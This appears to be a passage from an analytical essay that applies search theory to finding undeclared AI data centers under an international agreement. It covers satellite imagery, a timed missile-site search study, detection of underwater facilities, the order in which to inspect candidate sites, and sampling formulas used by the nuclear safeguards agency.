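The benefit of dummies depends on how sure the searchers need to be. In a numerical example with k = 2, Tatsuno and Kisi found that dummies reduced the expected length of the search by about two-thirds when the searchers required a 99.9 percent chance of finding a target that existed, but by only 5 percent when they required an 87 percent chance. In a search for hidden data centers, the dummies would have to be as well disguised as real data centers, because finding easy ones would lead the searchers to overestimate the sensor.

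### When to stop

A searcher who has found nothing must eventually decide to give up. Kishi and Tatsuno's simplest rule is to stop when the probability that the target exists falls below a chosen level. If that probability starts at 0.2 and the search stops when it reaches 0.01, the search needs a nominal coverage of 3.2 with a known sweep width, 4.9 if k = 4, and 24 if k = 1. The chance that such a search finds an existing target is 96 percent in all three cases, so a searcher who is less certain of the sweep width has to search longer for the same chance of success.

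Richardson and Belkin instead maximized the value of finding the target minus the cost of the search. In the version where the target may not exist, the searcher continues as long as the target's value times the chance of finding it in the next hour exceeds the cost of that hour. That chance falls as the target seems less likely to exist and the sensor seems less likely to find it.

This rule suits a salvage company, which gains nothing from learning that a wreck is not there. A government checking an agreement also wants reassurance. If another hour with a poor sensor is not worth the money but the probability of a hidden facility is still too high to ignore, the government has reason to change its method.

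### Facilities the sensor cannot see

Under the gamma distribution, the chance of a miss eventually approaches zero, however slowly. That is too optimistic if the sensor cannot detect some facilities at all. Let u be the probability that a hidden facility, if it exists, is of that kind. If the random search law applies to the others, the probability of detection at coverage C is

P = (1 − u)(1 − e^(−C))

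which never exceeds 1 − u. Unlimited searching therefore lowers the probability that a facility exists only to

ru/(1 − r + ru)

With r = 0.2 and u = 0.1, this is about 2.4 percent. A coverage of 3 already lowers the probability to 3.5 percent, and a coverage of 6 lowers it to 2.5 percent.

At a coverage of 3, the searchers have a 14.5 percent chance of missing a facility that exists. Of this, 10 percentage points come from facilities the sensor cannot detect and 4.5 from facilities it could have detected but missed. More coverage can reduce only the 4.5 points. At a coverage of 6, facilities the sensor cannot detect account for 98 percent of the chance of a miss.

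A different sensor can reduce both parts. Suppose the searchers stop at a coverage of 3 and then use a second method that finds only half of all hidden facilities, including half of those the first sensor cannot detect. The chance of a miss falls from 14.5 to 7.2 percent, and the probability that a facility exists falls to 1.8 percent, which is lower than the first sensor could achieve with unlimited effort.

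*Optimal search using two nonconcurrent sensors* (Persinger, 1973) shows how to divide a search between two sensors that cannot operate at the same time, and includes an example in which the sweep width is known for one sensor and uncertain for the other. The analysis ignores the time needed to switch between sensors. In a search for an undeclared data center, switching might mean negotiating access to a new kind of record, and the negotiation could take longer than the search.

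Nobody has measured u for undeclared data centers, but published assessments suggest that it is above zero. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that searchers cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities with full confidence, even those with AI computing capacity equal to 10,000 or 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* finds that no single detection method eliminates the option of hiding data centers underwater, and recommends combining methods that make up for one another's weaknesses.

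Layers of detection help less if they share a weakness. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) proposes finding hidden AI chips from their effect on the electricity grid, but sets aside sites that generate their own power. A data center in a mine with its own generators could escape both this method and satellite photographs of buildings. Suppose two methods each miss 10 percent of possible facilities, and unlimited searching with both finds nothing. If their blind spots are independent, the probability that a facility exists would fall from 20 percent to 0.25 percent. If both miss the same 10 percent, it would fall only to 2.4 percent.

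## Searching for data centers with satellites and other remote sensors

A wartime patrol plane could search only a small part of the ocean in a day, so the planner's main decision was where to send it. Satellites can photograph every country repeatedly without permission. In the three-province example, a satellite search could cover the coast, the plain and the mountains in the same week. The searchers would still have to notice a data center in the pictures and tell it apart from thousands of warehouses and factories.

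### Swath and sweep width

A satellite's swath is the width of the strip of ground it photographs in one pass. Its sweep width for data centers is usually much smaller, because analysts won't recognize every data center in the photographs. In the M-beta model, β is the swath and M is the fraction of data centers in the photographs that analysts recognize.

The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images of a swath 290 kilometers wide. Each pixel shows a square of ground 10 meters on a side, so a data center with a footprint of 100,000 square meters would fill about 1,000 pixels and be hard to overlook. But a large cooling fan is smaller than one pixel, and without such details an analyst could hardly tell what the building is for. If analysts could recognize only 2 percent of data centers in these images, the sweep width for data centers would be 5.8 kilometers. The sweep width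 for large new buildings of any kind might be close to the full 290 kilometers.

A sharper camera usually has a narrower swath. If its swath were 15 kilometers but analysts recognized 60 percent of data centers in its images, its sweep width would be 9 kilometers, larger than that of the satellite with the much wider view. Clouds also reduce sweep width. If they hid half of the ground on a typical pass, the sharper camera's average would fall to 4.5 kilometers.

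The details that matter are mostly outside the building. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, keeps a public database of AI data centers, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories:

- cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, usually rectangular units with fans on top
- backup generators, which are usually rectangular units in a row beside the building
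- a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid

None of the three is fully reliable. In China, a substation is often inside its own building, with only the cables showing. The standard data center of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space, but an owner who wanted to hide a data center might accept the extra cost.

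### Resolution, clouds and cost

In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, reports that analysts need satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better to identify the main features of a large data center. They need a resolution of about 30 centimeters to count the fans on a cooling unit.

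| Type of satellite | Resolution | What it can show | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free optical (Sentinel-2) | 10 m | Cleared land, roads, large buildings | Darkness, clouds, too coarse for cooling units |
| Commercial optical | 30–50 cm | Cooling units, generators, substations | Darkness, clouds, price |
| Older thermal (Landsat 8) | 100 m | Large areas of warm ground or water | Clouds, too coarse for single buildings |
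| Newer thermal (HotSat-2) | 3.5 m | Probably warm roofs and cooling equipment, day or night | Clouds, little experience with data centers |
| Commercial radar | Under 1 m at best | Buildings, construction work and ships, at night and through clouds | Images are hard to interpret |

Optical satellites pass over most places often enough to photograph a data center during construction. Two Sentinel-2 satellites together pass over the same land about every five days, so if construction takes a year, they have about 73 chances to photograph the site. Clouds cover roughly half of the world's land at any moment, which would leave about 36 clear views. Even if clouds hid the site nine times out of ten, the satellites would still get about seven clear views.

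The cost of high-resolution images is a bigger obstacle for people outside government than for governments. FAS gives commercial prices of roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and calls recent high-resolution images prohibitively expensive for many users. At $15 per square kilometer, photographing a country of a million square kilometers once would cost $15 million. By Epoch AI's cost model, a data center with 100 megawatts of computing equipment costs about $3.8 billion. States that cared enough to negotiate limits on such data centers could probably afford the images, and some have their own satellites.

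Analysts then have to look at them. This work may be the bottleneck, depending on how fast analysts can search and how much they miss. The best published measurements come from a search for a different kind of facility.

### A measured search for missile sites

Marcum et al. (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, timed people as they searched satellite images of about 94,000 square kilometers of southeastern China. Public sources already listed 14 Chinese anti-aircraft missile sites in the area. Three students with several hundred hours of experience reading satellite images, but no experience with missile sites, received a one-hour briefing and about 15 example pictures. They searched separately, without knowing how many sites there were.

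All three found two sites that were not on the list, which brought the total to 16.

| Student | Hours | Sites found | Sites missed | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 77 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 62 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 42 | 14 | 2 | 0 |

On average, the students searched nearly 1,600 square kilometers an hour and recognized 85 percent of the sites. At that rate, one analyst could search a country of a million square kilometers in about 640 hours, or 16 working weeks, which is very little effort for a government. Searching longer didn't reliably improve the results. The second student took 20 hours more than the third and found two fewer sites.

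The researchers had divided the area into ten squares, and five of the students' seven misses were in the square that includes the city of Guangzhou. The students missed 42 percent of their chances there and 6 percent elsewhere, even though they spent the most time on that square. Dense building may have made the sites harder to pick out. If the students took the squares in numerical order, they also searched that square first, when they had the least practice.

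Marcum et al. then trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on 94 missile sites in other parts of China. The program cut the images into 19.7 million small overlapping squares, scored each one, and grouped the high-scoring squares into about 2,100 candidate locations. Together, the candidates covered 0.15 percent of the land the program had processed. Six other people reviewed them, taking between 27 and 59 minutes. Four found 15 sites, one found 14, and one found 11.

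The fastest and slowest reviewers both found 15 sites, so lack of time did not limit them. The fastest had co-written the study and written the briefing. All six reviewers missed the same site, and additional reviewers would have missed it too, because it was never among the candidates. The neural network had detected it with 99.999 percent confidence, but the grouping step discarded the detection as a probable error because there were no others next to it.

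The three students who searched by eye had all found that site. But in the Guangzhou square, every reviewer who used the program found all four sites, while none of the unaided students had found more than three.

Automated searches can produce many false alarms. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) calculate that a detector with 99 percent accuracy would make 88,000 errors in a typical scan of 10,000 square kilometers. Such a scan covers millions of image squares and almost none contain a target, so nearly all the errors would be false alarms. They searched part of China with a better network, which found all 16 sites along with 338 false candidates. They then used other networks to check the area around each candidate for parts of a missile site, such as launch pads and launch vehicles. This reduced the false candidates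 to 39 without losing a real site. A stricter version reduced them to 11 but missed one real site.

Cannaday and colleagues tried more than 200 combinations of methods on these 16 sites and reported the best, so results would probably be somewhat worse in a new area. Both studies also rely on a circular count of sites, because the researchers had no list from the Chinese military and used search results to judge whether the 16 were complete. Marcum et al. are extremely confident that the area held no others because so many people found no more. But those people had all learned from the same kind of examples and could have overlooked the same unusual site.

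### Why data centers are harder to recognize

A missile site of this kind is 200 to 250 meters across and has launch pads in a distinctive pattern. A data center is a large building whose identifying equipment can be indoors. An analyst can look by eye for its fans, generators and substation, just as Cannaday and colleagues used extra networks to look for the parts of a missile site, but neither method will work if the data center's owner hides that equipment.

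A search would also have to rule out many legitimate facilities. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above that size, which is probably an undercount, and most of them would not be secret AI facilities. Below 10 megawatts, the number of data centers rises into the thousands. Cryptocurrency mines are also buildings full of hot computers, and the United States alone has at least 137 of them, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts.

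These look-alikes could make analysts' time scarce after all. Suppose a first pass over a country of a million square kilometers takes 640 hours and produces 5,000 large buildings that might be data centers. If an analyst needs two hours to check each one against sharper images and other records, the checks take 10,000 hours, about 16 times as long as the first pass. Where sensors can photograph all the land often, analysis therefore takes most of the effort, but extra analysts would not help find a data center that the first pass fails to recognize as suspicious.

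### What open searches have found

Epoch AI's database is the most extensive public attempt to locate AI data centers. Its researchers, whose work 404 Media covered in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, usually learn of sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media rather than from a blind search. They then use satellite images and building permits to study the sites.

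When a tip gives only a city or county, the researchers search images of that area by eye. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked through images of the county and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. In search theory terms, the news report had raised the probability of containment for the county to almost 1, and the Indiana data center had raised the probability of recognition. The researchers also find sites by accident. While looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers.

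When the database opened in November 2025, it covered 13 large sites in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that these held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, a share it gave as about 15 percent. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI reported that it had 96 sites by late November and estimated its share of capacity on December 3 at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

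The 46 percent is a share of computing capacity, not the probability of finding a hidden data center. One giant site counts for more than dozens of small ones, and Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 megawatts may be missing. The owners of the listed sites mostly announced them, or at least applied for permits. But the figure could also understate what a government could find. The researchers give priority to the largest sites and mostly leave out any that opened before 2024, so they never looked for some of the missing capacity.

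The database also shows how much the search depends on tips. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, only three of the 86 sites were in China, which reflects what researchers could verify from open sources rather than where companies are building. China has fewer advanced chips, but satellites can photograph Inner Mongolia as easily as Texas, so the difference in public records must explain much of the gap.

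Satellite images can help researchers learn a good deal about a Chinese data center once they know about the site. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate that a campus in Inner Mongolia had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* lists one of the campus's buildings as operational partly because of colored streaks on its cooling fans. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so only a turning fan leaves these streaks.

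Researchers with other aims also begin with records. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) took the locations of large American data centers from commercial databases, then used aerial images, some with a resolution of 3 centimeters, to check that each location fell on a building that could reasonably be a data center.

### Ajman and Memphis

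The two cases in the FAS study show how satellite images can help check a company's claims about a known site. In October 2024 the company Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth, so the claim was accurate. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel still looked incomplete in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the images also made its original plan to open by September 2025 look unrealistic. It later said the first phase would be completed in December 2026.

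An image from May 2024, five months before Khazna's announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units near the site. Nobody could have known from that image alone that a data center would follow. An analyst today can interpret these early signs correctly because the later ones are also available.

Elon Musk's company xAI built a data center called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. FAS reports that the company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but that aerial photographs showed 35 at the site by April 2025. Campaigners had hired an airplane to take the photographs, though a good satellite image could also have shown the turbines. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. The aerial photographs revealed a violation because the photographers knew where to go and what the permits allowed.

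FAS also tested how well images reveal a site's size. Two substations looked similar, and one had a known capacity of about 150 megawatts, so FAS inferred that the other could supply about as much. The local utility's plans were consistent with this estimate. Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300. That range would be narrow enough to show that the site was far above a threshold of 10 megawatts, but not to show whether it exceeded a limit of 250.

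In both cases the analyst knew the location in advance. FAS concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch", because even very large ones can look too generic, and smaller ones can occupy existing buildings. FAS describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual.

### Why repeated images are not independent looks

Taking another image of a disguised data center can help when the first was inconclusive, because some causes of a miss change between images, such as clouds, shadows and the analyst's attention. But if the generators are indoors and the roof looks like a warehouse roof, that part of the disguise will be the same in every image.

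In an earlier example, analysts recognized 60 percent of hidden data centers, and disguises concealed the other 40 percent in every image. If clouds also hid each building on half of all satellite passes, ten passes would almost guarantee at least one clear view, but the analysts would still find only about 60 percent. A planner who treated each pass as an independent 30 percent chance of success would expect them to find 97 percent.

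If the search found nothing, that planner would lower the probability that a facility exists from 0.2 to 0.007, when the correct value is 0.09. This mistake is easy to make with satellites because they produce many similar images cheaply.

An image taken at a different stage of a building's life can count as a new look. FAS points out that before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how the owner plans to arrange rows of computers. Disguising the building later doesn't remove that image from the archive. But an owner who moves into an existing warehouse leaves no such record.

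Thermal images could also help find data centers, which turn nearly all their electricity into heat that repainting the roof doesn't remove. HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, may be sharp enough to show which buildings and cooling units are warm. But bakeries, foundries and cold stores also give off heat, and an owner could send a data center's heat into a river or the sea. FAS lists thermal images of data centers as a subject for future research, and the fraction of disguised sites that analysts would recognize is unknown.

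### A data center on the seabed

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* considers a facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 35 meters below the surface. It would consist of 75 to 100 sealed containers, called pods, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed, and would draw 150 to 200 megawatts. Optical satellites can't image objects that deep, and radar gets almost no reflection from submerged objects. Searchers would have to look for the facility's heat and sound, or for the ships and factories needed to build it.

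#### Heat

The current carries the heat away, so the rise in temperature depends on how much water flows past. If the heat mixes evenly into that water,

temperature rise = heat released / (c × speed × width × depth)

where c is the heat needed to warm a cubic meter of seawater by one degree Celsius, about 4 million joules. The width is that of the cluster of pods, and the depth is that of the layer into which the heat mixes. The study takes a case that favors the searcher: 200 megawatts of heat, a cluster 100 meters wide and a mixing depth of only 10 meters. At a current of 0.17 meters per second, the water warms by 0.3 degrees. Coastal currents are usually well above that speed, and at 0.5 meters per second the rise is only 0.1 degrees.

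Sea temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5 degrees even in the steadier ocean basins, so the study concludes that satellites would be unlikely to detect the heat in most open coastal water. In a lake or a sheltered inlet, where the water moves at perhaps 0.005 meters per second, even a wider cluster releasing 150 megawatts would warm the water by 0.7 to 2.4 degrees. An owner would therefore avoid calm water, where building would otherwise be easiest.

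The comparison with natural variation may slightly overstate the difficulty. An analyst would compare a patch of sea with the water next to it, not with a whole ocean basin, and could average many images because the pods don't move. But tides would move the warm patch, and the available satellites are poorly suited to the job. Landsat 8 has pixels 100 meters wide, about the size of the cluster. HotSat-2 is much sharper, but it lacks the pair of infrared channels that other satellites use to correct sea temperatures for moisture in the air.

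#### Sound

Underwater transformers hum steadily at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power supply. The study estimates the whole cluster's hum at 127 to 147 decibels, measured one meter away on the scale used under water. A listening device needs to receive about 75 decibels to distinguish the hum from background noise, so the sound can lose 52 to 72 decibels on the way. In shallow water the loss is roughly 15 × log₁₀(r), where r is the distance in meters, which gives a detection range of 3 to 60 kilometers.

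The study narrows this to a working range of 5 to 20 kilometers, because the seabed absorbs more sound over long distances than the formula accounts for. Even this range is uncertain, because the study's estimate of the hum has a margin of error of 15 decibels, enough to change the calculated range by a factor of ten. The background noise figure also comes from a deep-water site, and coasts are generally noisier.

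A buoy that detects everything within 5 to 20 kilometers covers 10 to 40 kilometers of coastline. If that length is treated as its sweep width, searchers would need at least 25 to 100 buoys at once to cover 1,000 kilometers of coast, depending on the detection range.

The buoys' detection circles only touch one another, so the calculation works only for pods exactly on the line of buoys. If the pods could be anywhere in a state's territorial sea, which extends 22 kilometers from shore, a single row of buoys with a 20-kilometer range would have to be closer together, requiring 30 buoys instead of 25. Buoys with a 5-kilometer range would have to be in three rows, each covering a third of the width, requiring about 440 buoys instead of 100.

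The naval buoys that the study considers last up to 8 hours, so a continuous watch along the original single row would use 75 to 300 buoys a day. Searchers may not need a continuous watch, because a data center that trains AI models runs day and night. They could move along the coast with a few buoys at a time, unless the owner noticed the search and switched the facility off. Locating a sound would take at least two buoys within range of it, which roughly doubles the number of buoys again.

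Recognizing a data center by its sound is harder than detecting the sound. Ships' generators, offshore platforms, pumping stations and wind farms hum at the same frequencies. A single offshore wind turbine, at about 156 decibels, is louder than the study's estimate for the entire data center. The searchers would have to show that a sound came from a fixed point with no declared installation and had the right pattern of higher tones. The sweep width for recognizing a data center could therefore be far smaller than the 10 to 40 kilometers for noticing a hum, especially if the owner built next to a wind farm.

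An underwater drone with sonar could resolve the question by imaging the seabed. But an alert coastal state could easily detect the drone, its sonar and the ship that launched it, and most of the buoys would also have to be inside the state's territorial sea. The study concludes that the agreement would have to expressly permit such drone surveys.

#### Construction and maintenance

The best time to find an underwater data center is before it starts operating. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables that the data center would need. Most of these ships broadcast their positions. If a ship turns off its transmitter, radar satellites can still detect it, and analysts can compare the radar image with the broadcasts to see which ship has stopped broadcasting. The data center's pods have to come from shipyards that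 can build pressure vessels, and the study assumes that only 20 to 30 yards are suitable.

Searching a few dozen ships and yards is much less work than searching 1,000 kilometers of water, but it has to happen at the right time. It would give no warning of a cable that a state laid before the agreement or under cover of an ordinary wind farm project.

Repair visits might give satellites a second chance to detect the data center. When Meta trained one of its large models on 16,384 H100 chips, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults increase in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many would need only a restart, and Microsoft found that servers in a sealed underwater capsule failed at about one-eighth of the usual rate. But somebody has to clean or reconnect faulty network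 cables by hand, and according to the study, ships would probably visit often enough for satellites to notice. A state could avoid some of these visits by installing a lot of spare equipment, but that would make the project slower and more expensive.

According to the study, the seabed is a much less likely hiding place than a mine or an ordinary industrial building. On land, trucks can deliver the computers in normal shipments, technicians can come and go without attracting attention, and there may be no unusual construction to see. Satellites would be more likely to detect a running facility on land than one under the sea, but they would largely lose the chance to detect it during construction, when they are most useful.

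## Inspecting a list of candidate sites

Satellite analysts who can't tell whether a building is a warehouse or a data center can still put it on a list of places worth visiting. Inspectors then choose a site, spend a few days there, and either find the hidden data center or leave without finding it.

For each site i, pᵢ is the probability that the hidden facility is there, qᵢ is the probability that one visit finds it if it is there, and cᵢ is the money or number of days a visit takes.

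### Which site to visit next

Suppose inspectors are sure that a single hidden facility is at one of three sites:

| Site | p | q | c (days) | pq | pq/c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Warehouse | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.135 |
| Factory | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.088 |
| Mine | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The inspectors should start at the warehouse, even though the factory is the most likely site and a visit there has the best chance of success. Starting at the warehouse delays the factory visit by 2 days. That delay matters only if the factory visit would have found the facility, which has probability 0.35, so it adds an average of 0.35 × 2, or 0.70 days, to the search. Starting at the factory would delay the warehouse visit by 4 days, adding an average of 0.27 × 4, or 1.08 days.

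The same comparison works for any two consecutive visits to different sites. Site i should come before site j if pⱼqⱼcᵢ is less than pᵢqᵢcⱼ, which is the same as

pᵢqᵢ/cᵢ > pⱼqⱼ/cⱼ

To find the facility as quickly as possible on average, the inspectors should always go next to the site with the largest pq/c. Swapping two consecutive visits improves any schedule that breaks this rule.

After a failed visit they update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, as after any unsuccessful search. If the warehouse visit fails, its 0.3 shrinks to 0.03 (0.3 × 0.1), and dividing by the new total of 0.73 gives 0.04 for the warehouse, 0.68 for the factory and 0.27 for the mine. Dividing by the total doesn't change the ranking, so the inspectors can work out the schedule before they leave home:

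| Visit | Site | Total days | Chance that this visit finds the facility | Total chance of success |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Warehouse | 2 | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| 2 | Factory | 6 | 0.350 | 0.620 |
| 3 | Factory | 10 | 0.105 | 0.725 |
| 4 | Mine | 15 | 0.100 | 0.825 |
| 5 | Warehouse | 17 | 0.027 | 0.852 |
| 6 | Mine | 22 | 0.050 | 0.902 |

They search the factory twice before they try the mine, because a second look there is quicker and slightly more likely to succeed.

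Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, credits the rule to Blackwell, whose solution another author reported in 1964, and independently to Black (1965). Black proves it graphically, drawing each visit as a triangle with the cost as its base and the chance of success as its height. The average search time is shortest when the steepest triangles come first. *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* (2023) notes that the rule is also a case of the Gittins index. The index solves one version of the problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts.

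The proof requires each repeat visit to a site to be less worthwhile than the one before. This holds if q and c stay the same, because each failure multiplies the chance of success on the next visit by 1 − q. *The Role of the Neyman-Pearson Lemma In the Theory of Discrete Search* (Kadane, 1967) allows the chance and cost to vary from visit to visit, provided that the ratio of chance to cost never rises. The ratio could rise if inspectors spent most of their first visit to a mine learning their way around. A team that ranked the mine by that visit would then wait too long to go there.

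### Budgets, quotas, notice and travel

Kadane's problem was to maximize the probability of finding the object for a fixed total cost. The rule solves it whenever the budget runs out exactly at the end of a scheduled visit. With 6 days, no plan gives the inspectors a better chance than one visit to the warehouse and one to the factory.

With 5 days, the rule fails. After the warehouse they have 3 days left, which is too short for the factory. A second visit to the warehouse brings their chance of success to 0.30, but they could have had 0.35 by going only to the factory. Choosing the best set of visits is now a knapsack problem, like packing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Kadane showed how to put bounds on the best plan's chance of success. Here it is at least 0.27, the chance from one warehouse visit, and at most 0.53, the chance if they could spend the remaining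 3 days on three-quarters of a factory visit and get three-quarters of the benefit. The bounds are much closer together when each visit uses only a small part of the budget.

An agreement might instead limit the number of visits. Every visit then uses one unit of the quota, so the inspectors should rank the sites by pq alone. They would start at the factory. With three visits, they would go to the factory twice and the warehouse once, for a 0.725 chance of success. If the agreement also banned repeat visits, they would visit the factory, the warehouse and the mine once each, and their chance would fall only slightly, to 0.72. Combining a quota with a limit on days makes this a knapsack problem again.

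Notice periods can also change the order. If the inspectors must announce each visit 5 days ahead, and can't announce one until they have finished the last, the visits effectively take 7, 9 and 10 days, and the factory ranks just above the warehouse. The rule still works with these longer times, but it fails if a visit to one site gives the owner time to hide things at the others. Suppose the first visit halves q at every other site. Visiting the warehouse and then the factory gives a 0.445 chance of success, while the reverse order gives 0.485 in the same 6 days.

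Travel makes planning harder, because the time needed to reach a site depends on where the inspectors were before. *Provable Methods for Searching with an Imperfect Sensor* (Chakraborty, Kasthurirangan and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot that must search scattered points before a deadline. It proves that the problem is NP-hard even if all the points lie on one line, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. It also proves that when travel times are proportional to straight-line distances, the robot never needs to return to a point it has left.

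If each move between the three sites took 2 days, the six visits in the table would involve four moves and take 30 days. Grouping the visits by site would give the same 0.902 chance of success in 26 days. A team with no deadline might still prefer to leave a site and come back, since it could find the facility sooner on average that way.

### Empty lists and several facilities

The facility may not be on the list. Chew (1973), in *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem*, represented this possibility with an "unsearchable" location with its own probability. Adding this location scales down the other probabilities by the same factor, so the ranking of the sites stays the same, but it affects when to give up. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* proves that if finding the object is worth the same at every site, the searcher should either visit a site with the largest pq/c or stop.

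The decision is more complicated when some finds are worth more than others. *Optimal Search and Stop in Continuous Search Process* (Iida, 1984) gives an example with two sites in which the next unit of effort would earn at most 0.98 of its cost, yet the search is worth starting. If searching the site with the smaller reward fails, the target is more likely to be at the other site, and the larger reward there justifies the early loss. A government that would gain far more from finding a giant data center than a small one could be in this position.

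There may also be several facilities. Morse pointed out that the probabilities for separate sites then need not add up to 1. If the sites are independent, a failed visit to one leaves the probabilities for the others unchanged. But a state that has hidden one data center in a mine may have hidden others the same way, so each visit to a mine changes the probabilities for the other mines. Assaf and Zamir (1985) found in *Optimal Sequential Search* that the best search order may be very different from the classical one when there are several objects and the searcher is unsure how they are distributed.

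Inspectors can often do some cheaper checks before a visit. Morse worked out a similar problem for prospectors, who can survey a site with instruments before they pay to dig. In one of his models, the survey makes the decision to dig more accurate, and the prospector should first survey the sites where p(1 − p) times the value of a find is largest, with p being the probability of a find. If all finds are equally valuable, those are the sites with p closest to 0.5. By this reasoning, if inspectors already think a site is 95 percent likely to hold a data center, they should spend little on further checks and visit it.

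### Inspecting sites at random

The index rule needs a separate p for every site. Inspectors who have no basis for ranking the sites, or who don't want the owner to predict their visits, can choose at random.

Let the list have N sites, d of which violate the agreement, and let the inspectors visit n. A given violation has a chance n/N of being among the sites they choose, and a visit detects it with probability q. They therefore miss it with probability 1 − nq/N. Treating the d violations as independent, the chance of detecting at least one is

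P = 1 − (1 − nq/N)^d

With N = 500, n = 50, d = 5 and q = 0.8, each violation goes undetected with probability 0.92. All five go undetected with probability 0.92⁵, or 0.66, so the inspectors have a 34 percent chance of finding at least one. The detections aren't quite independent, because a visit used on one site can't be used on another, but the exact calculation also gives 34 percent.

| Sites visited out of 500 | One violation | Five violations | Twenty violations |
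|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 8% | 34% | 81% |
| 150 | 24% | 75% | 99.6% |
| 250 | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When nq/N is small, the formula is close to 1 − e^(−dnq/N), which is the random search law with the expected number of detections, here 0.4, in place of coverage. For a single violation, though, the chance of detection rises in proportion to the number of sites visited, because inspectors don't repeat sites the way an aircraft on a random track searches the same areas again. They would lose that advantage if they drew a new random sample each year without regard to earlier visits. After three years of 50 visits each, they would have a 71 percent chance of finding at least one of five lasting violations, compared with 75 percent if they never repeated a site.

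All these figures hold only if the violations are on the list. If there is a 0.7 probability that the list contains all five and a 0.3 probability that it contains none, the chance of finding at least one falls from 34 percent to 24 percent. A government that initially put the probability that the five facilities existed at 0.2 would lower it only to 0.16 after 50 visits that found nothing.

The chance of success also depends on why sites are missing from the list. Suppose that each of the five facilities has its own independent 0.7 chance of being listed, instead of all five being listed or all five being missing. Fifty visits then have a 25 percent chance of success, about the same as in the all-or-nothing case. But inspecting all 500 sites would succeed 98 percent of the time, compared with at most 70 percent in the all-or-nothing case. A state that hides every facility by the same method,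 one that the list's compilers have not thought of, is closer to the all-or-nothing case.

Even a rough ranking can do much better than random choice. If analysts could narrow the 500 sites to 100 that included all five violations, 50 random visits among those 100 would succeed 92 percent of the time. Even if inspectors found nothing whenever the narrowing was wrong, it would be worth using if it had at least a 37 percent chance of being right.

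### The Atomic Energy Agency's formula

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons, also relies on samples. It wants a high probability of finding at least one defective item if the defects add up to a "significant quantity" of material, according to Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. The usual formula for the number of items to check is

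n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

where β is the acceptable chance of missing every defect. This is the formula for random visits, with q = 1, solved for n. For 500 items, five defects and a 10 percent chance of a miss, it gives 185. The exact answer is 184. Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, note that the formula can ask for up to three items too many.

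If q were 0.8, inspectors would need 231 visits for the same result. If the list contained only one violation, they could not reach 90 percent, because visiting every site once would give them an 80 percent chance of finding it.

The Agency derives d from the quantity of material of concern. For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kilograms, about the amount at which the Agency can no longer rule out a nuclear explosive. Krieger and colleagues consider a pond with 2,500 used fuel assemblies, each containing 96 fuel pins and about 2 kilograms of plutonium. A thief could get 8 kilograms by emptying four assemblies or by taking one pin from each of 384. Inspectors are unlikely to choose one of the four empty assemblies, but would easily recognize it if they did. They are more likely to choose one of the 384 assemblies with a missing pin, but the change is harder to detect.

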